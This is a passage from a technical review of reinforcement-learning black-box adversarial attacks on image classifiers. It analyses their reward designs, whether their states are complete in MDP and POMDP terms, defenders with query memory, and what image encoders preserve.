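$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\tilde{x}_t & \text{if } \log p_y(\tilde{x}_t) < \log p_y(x_t)\\ x_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

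The reward is the fall in log-probability, $r_t = \log p_y(x_t) - \log p_y(x_{t+1})$, which is positive for an accepted action and zero for a rejected one.

Suppose the victim gives a picture of a horse a probability of 0.90 of being a horse, and the agent changes five values by 0.05 each. The L2 norm of the change is

$$\sqrt{5 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.112$$

which is the most that any single action can add. The budget in the main experiments is 0.3, so the projection does nothing yet. If the probability of "horse" falls to 0.84, the environment accepts the candidate and the reward is $\log 0.90 - \log 0.84 \approx 0.069$. If the next action would raise the probability to 0.86, the environment rejects it. The reward is zero, the image stays as it was, and the agent has used up a query.

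Since one action adds at most 0.112, using the whole budget of 0.3 takes at least three steps. Three steps are enough if, for example, the agent changes the same five values in the same directions each time. Each value would then change by 0.15, giving a norm of 0.335, and the projection would shrink each change to 0.134. If every action changes five new values, the agent needs eight steps to reach 0.3. An attack can succeed before it uses the whole budget, but successful Max Loss attacks took a few hundred queries on average.

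The second process, RL Min Norm, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It has no projection. Instead, it accepts a candidate if

$$c\,\big(\|x_t-x_0\|_2 - \|\tilde{x}_t-x_0\|_2\big) + \big(\log p_y(x_t) - \log p_y(\tilde{x}_t)\big) > 0$$

so a larger $c$ makes distortion more expensive. But the reward in the paper's next equation attaches $c$ to the other term:

$$r_t = c\,\big(\log p_y(x_t) - \log p_y(x_{t+1})\big) + \big(\|x_t-x_0\|_2 - \|x_{t+1}-x_0\|_2\big)$$

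The difference matters because Domico and colleagues set $c$ to 0.01 on CIFAR-10. With that value, the first action on the horse scores $0.069 - 0.01 \times 0.112 \approx 0.068$ under the acceptance rule, so the environment accepts it as an improvement. The reward as printed would be $0.01 \times 0.069 - 0.112 \approx -0.111$, which penalizes the same action. The printed reward is probably a mistake, because they later restate it with $c$ multiplying the distortion. They also found that raising $c$ reduced both distortion and success, as expected under the restated version.

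### Adding and removing noise

*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) describes RLAB, a reinforcement learning attack that can undo its earlier changes. RLAB divides the image into small patches, 2 by 2 pixels in the main experiments, and measures how much the probability of the correct class would shift if it added Gaussian noise to each patch or removed noise already there. It then ranks the patches in two lists, one for adding noise and one for removing it. The agent's input is the two lists, the class probabilities and the L2 distances from the original image over the last four steps.

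The agent decides only how many patches to change. If it chooses $N$, RLAB adds noise to the top $N+1$ patches on the first list and removes noise from the top $N$ on the second. For ImageNet, $N$ is at most 8. The rankings, which are not learned, determine which patches change.

Producing those rankings appears to require a separate output from the victim model for every patch. A 224 by 224 image has 12,544 patches of this size, so the attacker would need much more black-box access than one query per step.

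In a later version, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, let the agent choose the two numbers separately, provided that it adds noise to more patches than it removes it from. The agent can also choose between noise, blur, brightness changes and dead pixels. They define "probability dilution" as

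$$PD = -\frac{1}{\log(1/p_y)} + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log(1/p_k)}$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ most probable wrong classes, and the reward is the change in $PD$ divided by the change in L2 distance. For example, if the correct class drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and the runner-up rises from 0.3 to 0.4, then with $n=1$ the dilution rises by 0.78. If the L2 distance grew by 0.1, the reward is 7.8.

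Dividing by the change in distance makes the reward misleading if removing noise brings the image closer to the original. If the distance shrank by 0.1, the same shift in probabilities would give a reward of −7.8, although the result is better in both respects. Sarkar and colleagues expect the distance to grow at each step because the agent always adds more patches than it removes, but removing patches that have accumulated a lot of noise could make it shrink.

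The RLAB paper justifies the two-way action, which adds and removes noise together, by comparing the attack to a board game. A program that plays board games looks several moves ahead, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of moves. An attacker, unlike a player, can take moves back, and the paper argues that adding and removing noise together is equivalent to replaying all the earlier moves, with only the computation needed to look one move ahead. The equivalence is loose, because a search several moves ahead can find two changes that work only in combination, whereas RLAB ranks each patch by its effect alone and would put neither near the top. Removal does let the attacker get rid of noise that later changes have made unnecessary.

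### Policies that receive only labels

DBAR is the simplest of these processes. The state is an original image, and the action is an entire perturbation $\eta$, which the policy draws from a normal distribution. The reward is

$$r = \pm\frac{1}{\|\eta\|_\infty}$$

with a plus sign if the victim errs and a minus sign if it doesn't. A successful perturbation of size 0.04 earns 25 and one of size 0.02 earns 50, so success encourages smaller perturbations. A failure at 0.04 earns −25 and a failure at 0.1 only −10, so failure encourages larger ones.

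The context-free version of DBAR trains on a single image. The context-aware version trains on many and picks the next image at random after each action. The action does not affect the next state in either version, so Huang and colleagues credit each reward only to the action that produced it. An episode is a fixed number of independent attempts. Context-aware DBAR therefore learns across images but does not make sequential decisions. RIBA neither learns across images nor makes sequential decisions.

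RLGPA, the attack that restores altered values to their originals, also receives only labels, but its decisions depend on one another. Zhou and colleagues give the policy 56 numbers about the progress of the search and no pixels. Each of the policy's seven actions combines an order for testing the altered values with a group size. One order starts with the smallest changes, another with the groups whose changes are largest on average, and a third, called Memory, with the values that have failed the fewest earlier tests. The standard group is 0.2% of the values still altered, or six values out of 3,000, and some actions double or halve it.

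| Attack | Victim's output | Agent's input | Action | Reward | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker (Tsingenopoulos and colleagues) | Class scores | Image features, target class, victim's scores | Change to all 784 pixels | Target's score and lead, plus a bonus for small actions | Success or 100 steps |
| RL Max Loss and RL Min Norm (Domico and colleagues) | Class scores | Current image, correct label, victim's scores | Change to 5 values, at most 0.05 each | Fall in log-probability of the correct label; Min Norm also counts distortion | Error or step limit |
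| RLAB (Sarkar and colleagues) | Class scores | Two ranked lists of patches, class probabilities, last four L2 distances | Number of patches to add noise to and remove it from | Shift in probability per unit of L2 distance | Error or 3,500 iterations |
| DBAR (Huang and colleagues) | Label only | Original image | Whole perturbation | ±1 divided by L-infinity size | Fixed number of steps |
| RLGPA (Zhou and colleagues) | Label only | 56 numbers about the search | One of 7 restoration rules | Roughly the share of attempted restorations that succeeded, plus bonuses | Queries run out or nothing is left to restore |

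These agents' inputs differ so much that they can't all contain everything relevant to the agents' decisions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's input omits the geometry of the image, while Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assert that their agent's input is complete.

### What makes the steps depend on one another

Whether an attack needs several steps depends on how much each action can change the image. Domico's agent needs at least three steps to use its full budget. AutoAttacker's agent can change every pixel at once, so a well-trained actor could in principle succeed with its first action, and later steps mostly let it correct mistakes.

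A limit on the total perturbation makes the value of one action depend on earlier ones, even against a linear classifier. Suppose Domico's agent has used its whole L2 budget of 0.3 and now changes five values it hasn't changed before by 0.05 each. The norm rises to 0.320, and the projection shrinks the entire perturbation by about 6%, including the earlier changes. To break even, the new action has to lower the victim's margin by at least 7% of the reduction from all the earlier actions together. An action that would have been worthwhile at the start can therefore weaken the attack later. An L-infinity budget doesn't have this effect, because it limits each value separately.

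Acceptance rules create a different kind of dependence. In RLGPA, a restored value stays restored, so an early choice can rule out better ones. For example, an image with three altered values, A, B and C, might stay mislabelled if the attacker restores A alone or both B and C, but not if it restores A with either of the others. Restoring A first then leaves two altered values, while restoring B and C leaves one. RLAB can recover from some such mistakes by removing noise, and Domico's agent can reverse an earlier change only if the reversal passes the acceptance test.

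Domico's acceptance rule also affects how strongly the agent is penalized for wasting queries. In RL Max Loss, the only penalty for a rejected action is that later rewards arrive one step later. With a discount of 0.99, one wasted query reduces the value of everything that follows by 1%, and a hundred reduce it by 63%. A rejection also leaves the state unchanged, so a deterministic policy would repeat the rejected action until the episode ended. PPO trains a stochastic policy, which can sample a different one.

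The best action can also change during an attack for simpler reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that restoring large groups, smallest changes first, made the most progress early. Late in the search, Memory at the standard group size restored 0.459 values per query, compared with 0.096 for the largest-first order and 0.038 for the smallest-first order.

All these dependencies come from the attacker's own rules, because the victim's output for an image doesn't depend on earlier queries. A defender who adapts to the attacker would add another dependency. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) models label-only attacks and defences as a turn-taking game in which neither side sees everything, and argues that an adaptive defence forces the attacker to adapt as well. Even DBAR would face a sequential problem if its earlier queries influenced how the defender treated its later ones.

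### Whether experience carries over

RLGPA provides the most direct evidence that experience on some images helps with others. Zhou and colleagues let the policy learn by attacking 40 CIFAR-10 images, then froze it and tested it on 20 different images. The median number of altered values left at the end was 23, compared with 165 for the policy before it had attacked anything, and results improved on all 20 images. The test is small, but the improvement can't have come from learning on the test images because the policy was frozen.

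Zhou and colleagues also compared the full policy with one that forgot everything between images. The forgetful policy left a median of 122.5 altered values, against 24.5 for the full one. This gap is not strong evidence for keeping experience, because learning starts only after 128 stored decisions and most attacks on a single image end before that. The forgetful policy was therefore barely trained, and its result was identical to that of a policy with training switched off. Experience did carry over between images, but it gave the full policy no advantage over Memory, the untrained rule mentioned earlier, which starts afresh on each image and did about as well.

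Since RLGPA's policy receives no pixels, it can only have learned which rules tend to work at which stage. The original argument was that a policy could do more than this and use a new image to decide how to attack it. Domico's agents do receive the image, and they performed about as well on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images they hadn't trained on as on the 5,000 they had. Context-aware DBAR needs no queries once trained, and fooled its victim on roughly half of its attempts on CIFAR-10. But a policy could achieve either result by learning changes that work on most images, without making much use of the one it is given. Withholding the image, or swapping it for another, would test how much the policy depends on it. Neither team reports doing this, although Zhou and colleagues ran equivalent tests on the 56 numbers their policy receives and found that it did use them.

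Training also takes queries, and Krone and colleagues regard attacks with a separate training phase as a different paradigm, since black-box attackers usually want to attack each image independently with as few queries as possible. Domico and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the training queries over a long period to avoid detection, or train against a substitute classifier. Using a substitute would save queries to the victim, but only if the policy still works on a classifier it has never attacked. Domico and colleagues expect that an attacker could adapt a trained policy to a new victim with less effort than training one from scratch, but leave this for future work.

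## The case that the attacker observes only part of the state

Most papers that attack classifiers with reinforcement learning present the attack as an MDP, which implies that the state holds everything relevant to the next decision. Domico and colleagues, for example, define their state as "information available to the adversary". In a POMDP, that information would be called an observation, and it may not include everything that matters to the decision. By contrast, the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most researchers who attack reinforcement-learning agents use POMDPs, because agents in realistic settings rarely see their whole environment.

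### The attack as a POMDP

| Component | In an attack on a classifier |
|---|---|
| State $s$ | Everything about the current attack that affects what happens next |
| Action $a$ | A change to the image |
| Transition $T(s' \mid s, a)$ | Apply the change, enforce the budget, query the victim, keep or reject the result |
| Reward $R(s, a)$ | For example, the fall in the log-probability of the correct label |
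| Starting distribution | Draw an image and its label from a dataset |
| Observation $o$ | The policy's input, such as a latent representation and the victim's scores |
| Observation function $O(o \mid s)$ | The encoder, and anything else that turns the state into the policy's input |

The victim classifier's parameters never change, so the classifier is part of the rules that produce the next state and the reward, not part of the state. A deterministic encoder produces exactly one observation for each state. The problem is partially observable if the observation leaves out information that the state must include.

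### What a complete state contains

A state is complete if it makes the process Markov, so that the earlier history doesn't matter. We can find what it must contain by listing every quantity that the rules of an attack use, apart from the action and the fixed victim.

In RL Max Loss, the attack that changes five values at a time within an L2 budget, the projection measures the perturbation from the original image $x_0$. The next image therefore depends on both $x_0$ and the current image $x_t$. The acceptance rule and the reward use the probability of the correct label $y$. The episode ends when the victim errs or the steps run out, so the number of steps taken, $t$, matters too. With a deterministic victim, nothing else does:

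$$s_t = (x_t,\; x_0,\; y,\; t)$$

The victim's scores for the current image are redundant in this formal sense, because $x_t$ and the victim determine them. For a targeted attack, the state must also include the target class.

The best action can depend on how many queries remain, so the step count is an easily overlooked part of the state. Suppose one action raises the loss by 0.3 and allows no further gain, while another raises it by only 0.1 but allows a gain of 0.5 on the next step. The first action is better with one query left, but the second is better with two. The policy can't infer the step count from the image, because a rejected action uses a query and leaves the image unchanged. RLGPA provides some evidence that this kind of information helps. Its policy normally receives the share of its query budget that remains and the phase of the search. When Zhou and colleagues withheld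 both, the median number of altered values left at the end rose from 24.5 to 30.5.

### Which published attacks have a complete state

The verdicts below are inferences from each paper's definitions, except where the paper itself acknowledges the gap.

RL Max Loss fails the test. Its agent receives neither the original image nor the step count. The three-pixel classifier shows why the original matters. As before, let each action change one pixel by at most 0.05, within an L-infinity budget of 0.1. One attack starts from $(0.55, 0.4, 0.8)$ and lowers pixel 1 twice. Another starts from $(0.5, 0.4, 0.8)$, wastes a query on a change that the environment rejects, and then lowers pixel 1 once. Both have now used two steps and reached $(0.45, 0.4, 0.8)$, to which the victim gives a 0.525 probability of "cat". The agent's input is the same in both, but its next action has different results:

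| | Original $(0.55, 0.4, 0.8)$ | Original $(0.5, 0.4, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Room left to lower pixel 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Image after lowering pixel 1 again | $(0.45, 0.4, 0.8)$, because the projection undoes the change | $(0.40, 0.4, 0.8)$ |
| Reward | 0 | 0.049 |
| Best next action | Raise pixel 2 | Lower pixel 1 |

This is aliasing, and adding the step count to the agent's input would not remove it.

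The same thing can happen with the real L2 budget of 0.3. If earlier actions have lowered five values by 0.134 each, they have used the whole budget, and lowering the same five again has no effect. But if the same current image came from an original in which those values were only 0.05 higher, the action would take full effect. This situation is probably not rare, because Domico and colleagues report a mean perturbation of 0.29 or 0.30 for successful Max Loss attacks, so most of them must end at or near the limit.

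Domico and colleagues' other attack, RL Min Norm, has no projection, but its reward includes the change in distance from the original image. A single action can change that distance by at most 0.112 either way. If $c$ multiplies the distortion, as they probably intended, then at their CIFAR-10 setting of 0.01, the unseen original can shift a reward by only about 0.002. This effect is real but tiny compared with the reward of 0.069 for lowering the probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.84. The agent struggled to reduce distortion and queries together, which Domico and colleagues attribute to the lack of a hard limit on distortion. The agent's inability to see its distortion may have contributed, but distortion had so little weight in the reward that the agent had little reason to reduce it anyway.

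Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, let their agent observe much more. It attacks traffic sign classifiers and receives the original image, the current image, the difference between them, the label and the step count. Each action sets one pixel of a 32 by 32 image to one of eight intensities, so there are 8,192 possible actions, and the agent can change up to 32 pixels. It loses a point per action, gains 10 for fooling the classifier and loses 10 if it runs out of changes.

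This state is complete and includes redundant information. The difference can be computed from the two images, and the original is formally unnecessary if the limit counts actions, because the attack has no projection and no reward for staying close to the original. The RL Max Loss agent, by contrast, needs the original but doesn't observe it.

Bakos and colleagues also vary the victim's output, from the label alone to the confidence for every class. The state is complete in every setting because it includes the image from which the victim computes these outputs. In one setting, the victim replaces the confidences for other classes with new random numbers at each query. This adds noise to the agent's input but hides nothing that affects the attack. Differences between the settings therefore reflect how much the victim's outputs help the agent learn, not the effect of an incomplete state.

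RIBA passes trivially because its state never changes. AutoAttacker fails, although its paper claims completeness, because its budget and step limit depend on the original image and the step count, and its agent receives neither. Zhou and colleagues more cautiously call RLGPA's process an approximation "rather than an exact Markov claim". RLGPA's 56 input numbers omit the image's geometry and the number of times each altered value has failed a restoration test. That count determines what the Memory rule will try next.

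### Four kinds of missing knowledge

It is tempting to call any attacker with limited knowledge partially observing, but this mixes up four different situations.

A policy may receive a lossy observation, such as a latent representation that omits some detail of the current image. The missing detail is part of the state and changes as the attack proceeds, so this is the standard case of a POMDP.

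Black-box access alone doesn't turn an attack into a POMDP. An attacker may see the complete state but not know the victim's parameters. If the victim is the same in every episode, $T$ and $R$ are unknown but fixed, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Some memoryless policy is then optimal against that victim, and training can in principle find it without the policy representing the victim explicitly.

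It is different if the victim changes from one episode to the next and the attacker isn't told which one it faces. The victim's identity, $\theta$, is then a hidden part of the state, though it stays constant during an episode. Suppose the attacker faces one of two victims with these margins:

$$g_A(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.8 \qquad\qquad g_B(x) = 0.5x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.25$$

Victims A and B both give the image $(0.5, 0.4, 0.8)$ a margin of 0.2, so their scores for it are identical. But A is most sensitive to pixel 1 and B to pixel 3. If the attacker lowers pixel 1 by 0.05, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.525 with A and 0.544 with B, so a policy that remembers the change it made can identify the victim from a single query. If the victims return only labels, both return "cat" and the query doesn't help the attacker tell them apart.

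Domico and colleagues train a separate agent for each victim, so this problem doesn't arise in their experiments. It would arise if one policy had to attack many victims, or a victim it wasn't trained on. Whether it arises also depends on how long the attacker has to learn. Training can adapt a policy to one victim over thousands of episodes, but in the first episode against a new victim, the policy has to infer what it needs from the victim's outputs.

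Finally, a defence may remember earlier queries. Its memory $m_t$ is hidden from the attacker and changes with every query, so the same image can get different answers at different times. An attacker who might face any of several victims with such a defence would need the state

$$s_t = (x_t,\; x_0,\; y,\; t,\; \theta,\; m_t)$$

and can observe neither of the last two.

### A defender with a memory

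In *Adversarial Markov Games*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) formalize the turn-taking game between an attacker and a defender. They first argue that the defender needs memory. A targeted label-only attack usually starts from an image that belongs to the target class. A perfect defender would mislead an attacker who submits this image but answer truthfully if an ordinary user submitted it. No function of the image alone can do both, so the defender must take earlier queries into account.

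Neither player sees the game's full state, and each has its own observations, actions and rewards. Queries from ordinary users are random events that neither player controls. *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, a shorter workshop paper, notes that each player's decisions become the other's observations.

The attacker observes the labels returned for its own queries. It doesn't know the victim's parameters or whether there is a defence. The defender sees the content of each query but not who sent it, and in the experiments the next query was equally likely to come from the attacker or an ordinary user. The defender keeps a record of queries it has judged hostile. If a new query is within a threshold distance of the latest of these, the defender returns the second most probable class instead of the first. The defender's action is to set this threshold.

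If an image loses the target label, the attacker can't tell whether the image has crossed the victim's decision boundary or the defender has returned a false label, because both states produce the same observation. The two states call for different next moves.

If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces what Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a belief-state MDP, an MDP whose state is that player's belief. A defender with a fixed policy can still change its answers, because its record keeps growing. In practice, the researchers treat both players' problems as POMDPs and give each agent a summary of the past instead of computing beliefs. For one attack, the attacking agent receives eight numbers, including the number of queries used so far, the distance still to cover and how often recent queries brought an improvement. It uses them to adjust the attack's settings rather than to choose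 pixels.

In their experiments, a defender with a memory changed the problem a great deal. They ran targeted attacks on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, allowing up to 5,000 queries each, and counted an attack as successful if the L2 perturbation fell below 3. HopSkipJump's success rate was 100% without a defence and 7% against a defender that used a fixed threshold for closeness. The rate recovered to 85% when a learned policy controlled HopSkipJump's settings. Learned control had made almost no difference without a defence, so the recovery must have come from coping with the defender. But this doesn't prove that the agent tracked the defender's hidden record, since better fixed settings might have done just as well. Against a defender that had itself learned when to mislead, the learned attack succeeded only 2% of the time.

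### When a compressed state is harmless

A policy doesn't need every detail of the state. Let $\phi$ be a function that compresses states, such as an encoder, and suppose it gives two states the same code, $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$. The compression loses nothing important if, for every such pair, every action $a$ and every possible next code $z'$,

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s':\,\phi(s') = z'} T(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s':\,\phi(s') = z'} T(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

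States that share a code must have the same rewards and lead to the same codes with the same probabilities. The codes then form an MDP whose best policy is also best for the original problem. This condition is called bisimulation, and Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) developed it for MDPs in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

In the three-pixel classifier, the images $(0.5, 0.4, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0.6, 0.8)$ both have a margin of 0.2. At the start of an attack on each, any permitted series of changes shifts both margins by the same amount, so the rewards are always equal and an encoder can merge the two. But it must not merge the two attacks that reached $(0.45, 0.4, 0.8)$ from different originals, although their current images are identical. A useful encoder for an attack therefore preserves information about how the victim will respond to changes and how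 much more change is permitted, which need not be the features that make an image recognisable.

If the victim classifier is linear and no pixel value comes near 0 or 1, the state can be reduced to the margin, how much each pixel can still change, and the step count. This reduction doesn't work for a deep network, because the effect of changing one pixel value depends on the others. Exact bisimulation might require keeping nearly the whole image.

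A weaker condition is that merged states have the same optimal action values, $Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a)$ for every action $a$. This guarantees that the same action is best in both states, even if the rewards arrive at different times. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) includes this condition and bisimulation in an ordering of conditions from strict to loose.

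An even weaker condition is that the merged states share only a best action. A good memoryless policy then exists, but training may not find it. Suppose the best policy would earn 1 from one merged state and 0.2 from the other. A learning algorithm that estimates one value for both can't tell that an earlier action leading to the first state is better than one leading to the second.

Approximate equality also gives some protection. Suppose the optimal action values of merged states never differ by more than $\eta$. A policy can pick one state from each group and use its best action throughout the group. Each decision then costs at most $2\eta$, and the total loss is at most

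$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and $\eta = 0.001$, the bound is 0.2. In log-probability, that is the difference between leaving the correct label with a probability of 0.50 and one of 0.41. This is a worst case, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

### How much the gap might cost

One could defend the published MDPs by arguing that the missing information hardly matters in practice, because the victim's outputs make up for it. The RL Max Loss agent receives the victim's scores at every step. Although these are formally redundant, without them the agent would have to learn to predict the victim's output from the image. Scores are even more useful to a policy that sees only a latent representation, because the victim computes them from the full image, including details the encoder dropped.

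The agent also has partial access to the original image through the current one, which looks almost exactly the same. An L2 perturbation of 0.3 amounts to about 0.005 per value across a CIFAR-10 image. The agent can't easily see which values it has already changed or by how much. The acceptance rule also limits the damage from a bad choice to one wasted query.

This reply is plausible, but scores describe only the current image, while the agent has to predict what a change will do. The two attacks that reached $(0.45, 0.4, 0.8)$ had identical scores, and so did victims A and B on the same image. A series of scores provides more information, but only a policy with some form of memory can use it. Wasted queries also matter to an attacker trying to use few queries.

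Domico and colleagues did not test an agent that also received the original image, so it is unknown how much leaving it out weakens the attack. Testing this would require only three more colour channels in the agent's input and a second training run.

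## What image encoders keep and discard

A policy that works from an encoder's output may lack details of the current image as well as the original. Encoders are attractive because images are large. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, and a 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528. Learning to interpret that many numbers from rewards alone could take many queries, whereas an encoder that already works on other images supplies useful features from the start.

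In the attack that Domico and colleagues built, the encoder's features pass through a layer of only 64 units before the policy chooses an action. This doesn't necessarily hurt the attack, because the policy doesn't need to reconstruct the image, and training on rewards can adjust the layers to keep whatever helps it choose. A frozen encoder, whose parameters stay fixed while the policy learns, can't adapt this way. If it discards a detail of the current image, the policy can't recover that detail from the encoder's output.

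A code isn't always smaller than the image. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, give the example of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. One version turns a 224 by 224 colour image into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors with 768 numbers each, for a total of 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as in the image. Averaging the grid into one vector would leave 768 numbers, but at 32 bits each they can still hold 24,576 bits, the size of a CIFAR-10 image at 8 bits per value. How much of the image survives therefore depends much more on the encoder's operations and training than on the length of the code.

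### How two images end up with the same code

Many encoders shrink an image by pooling. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its mean, and max pooling replaces it with its largest value. Take a block of four grey pixels and a victim that computes the margin $g = p_1 - p_2 - p_3 + p_4$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the top row and $p_3$ and $p_4$ the bottom row:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
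|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| Bottom row | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Average pooling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max pooling | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Victim's margin | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The attack changes no pixel value by more than 0.04, but it flips the victim classifier's label and leaves the output of both kinds of pooling unchanged. Downsampling by keeping only the top-left pixel of each block would reveal this attack, but it would hide any change to the other three pixels.

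Pooling removes fine patterns in particular, including effective ones such as Square Attack's one-pixel-wide stripes. If each stripe's sign is random, two neighbouring stripes have opposite signs about half the time, and averaging them cancels both.

Real encoders can avoid this loss of information because they compute many features before they pool. An encoder with a filter for $p_1 - p_2 - p_3 + p_4$ would produce 0.08 for one block and −0.08 for the other.

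Some image encoders, however, can't avoid discarding information. CLIP B/32, a coarser version of CLIP, cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Each patch has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, which the first layer maps linearly to 768 numbers. The map must send at least 2,304 independent directions of change to zero, so an attacker could alter a patch in any of those directions without affecting the code. A random change would rarely be invisible to the encoder, but on average at least three quarters of its squared length would lie in the discarded directions. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the first layer maps 768 values to 768 numbers, so it doesn't have to lose anything.

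*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compared 15 images with adversarially altered versions and found that the alterations changed DINOv2's patch codes more than CLIP B/32's. The mean cosine distance between the codes of corresponding patches, which is zero when two vectors point the same way, was about 0.05 for CLIP B/32 and between 0.13 and 0.18 for DINOv2, which has a 37 by 37 grid. The study attributes CLIP B/32's weak response to its coarse grid. That is plausible, but 15 pairs is a small sample and the two encoders were also trained differently.

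An encoder can also merge images by rounding. Vector quantisation replaces a value or vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) applies it to the inputs of reinforcement-learning agents to leave an attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. The same rounding would hide an attack policy's progress from the policy itself. If codebook entries are 0.1 apart, lowering a pixel from 0.52 to 0.47 has no visible effect because both values round to 0.5. Lowering it by another 0.05 changes the code to 0.4, so a policy without memory would observe a large change after the second action but none after the first, even though both actions were about the same size.

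### What the training objective preserves

An autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together to reproduce the image from the code. The usual training loss, mean squared error, gives almost no weight to changes as small as those an attack policy makes. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.3, the budget in most of the experiments by Domico and colleagues, contributes 0.09 to the total squared error of a CIFAR-10 image. If a decoder has an average squared error of 0.001 per value, its total squared error is about 3.07, or 34 times as much. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by improving edges and textures than by representing the perturbation.

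Training a classifier rewards only correct labels, so it doesn't encourage the network to keep details that don't help with labelling. Self-supervised methods use images without labels. Some train a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, which favours keeping detail. Others train it to produce similar codes for differently cropped or coloured versions of the same image, which favours discarding whatever differs between them.

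Allakhverdov and colleagues compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture but different training objectives. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in masked content and match its own outputs across views of an image. They froze each encoder and trained a separate decoder on 115,000 photographs to rebuild the image from the encoder's last-layer features. The reconstructions from SigLIP2's features were significantly better at all four image sizes they tried.

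The objective is the likely cause, but the two encoders' training data could also have contributed, since it came from the same collection but wasn't identical. The measure of quality is a bigger limitation for attacks. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared each reconstruction with its original by measuring the similarity of their embeddings (codes that summarise a whole image). Two images can have similar embeddings while differing by far more than 0.005 per pixel value, roughly the size of the changes an attack policy would need to track.

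Details missing from an encoder's final layer may still be present in earlier ones. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found that frozen vision encoders contain low-level details for reconstruction, and that combining the last several layers makes use of them. A designer could combine layers in the same way for an attack policy without retraining the encoder.

### Small changes in a reconstruction encoder

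The best measurements of how a bottleneck affects adversarial changes come from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Liao, Liang and colleagues trained networks to clean attacked ImageNet images before passing them to Inception v3, including an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer, and a U-net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail around the middle. Both learned to minimise the pixel distance between the cleaned image and the original. The attacks used L-infinity budgets of 4 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

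| Cleaning network | Distance from original, budget 4 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, budget 4 | Accuracy, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0140 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

The autoencoder's output was about 0.036 from the original whether the image was clean, lightly attacked or heavily attacked. Its blurring therefore changed the pixels more than the lighter attack did, and accuracy on clean images fell by 18 points. But the autoencoder also removed much of what made the attack work. This fits the expectation that a reconstruction encoder drops small, fine-grained changes.

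The code must have kept part of the attack, though, because accuracy still fell from 58.3% to 36.7% under the larger budget. Liao and colleagues trained this autoencoder specifically to remove adversarial noise, so an ordinary one might preserve more of the attack. The attacks did not take the cleaning network into account. This would be a serious weakness in a test of a defence, but it matters less here because an attack policy's changes are meant to fool the victim, not to get past the policy's own encoder.

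Reconstruction encoders are very sensitive to some small changes in an image, even if they discard many others. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes how to choose a slight distortion that moves an image's code close to that of a very different image, so that the decoder reconstructs the wrong picture. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still called this the best-performing attack on such networks.

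A variational autoencoder can also lose a small change because its encoder outputs a probability distribution and the code is a random draw from it. Suppose a change to the image shifts one number in the code by a tenth of its standard deviation. Someone guessing from a single draw of that number whether the change had happened would be right only 52% of the time. Giving the policy the mean of the distribution instead of a draw would avoid this.

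### Small changes in a classifier's features

The U-net results in the table point towards the opposite expectation. The U-net brought attacked images closer to the originals than they had been, yet accuracy under the lighter attack rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. Liao and colleagues explain this as "error amplification": the classifier's layers progressively enlarge the small perturbation that remains. They measure the perturbation at layer $l$ as

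$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

where $f_l$ is the output of that layer, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The three-pixel cat shows how $E_l$ can grow. The FGSM step changed the pixels by 17% in L2 norm, but it changed the margin by 175%.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found the same growth in convolutional networks. Its pictures of feature maps, which are grids of a layer's outputs, show attacked images producing activity in regions with no relevant content. But the growth varies across layers. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) found that a normalised distance between clean and attacked features stays small through the convolutional layers and rises sharply in the fully connected layer near the output, although cosine distance does grow in the convolutional layers. A policy's observations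 would therefore depend on which layer its designer chose, and a claim that a classifier amplifies perturbations needs to specify the layer and the measure.

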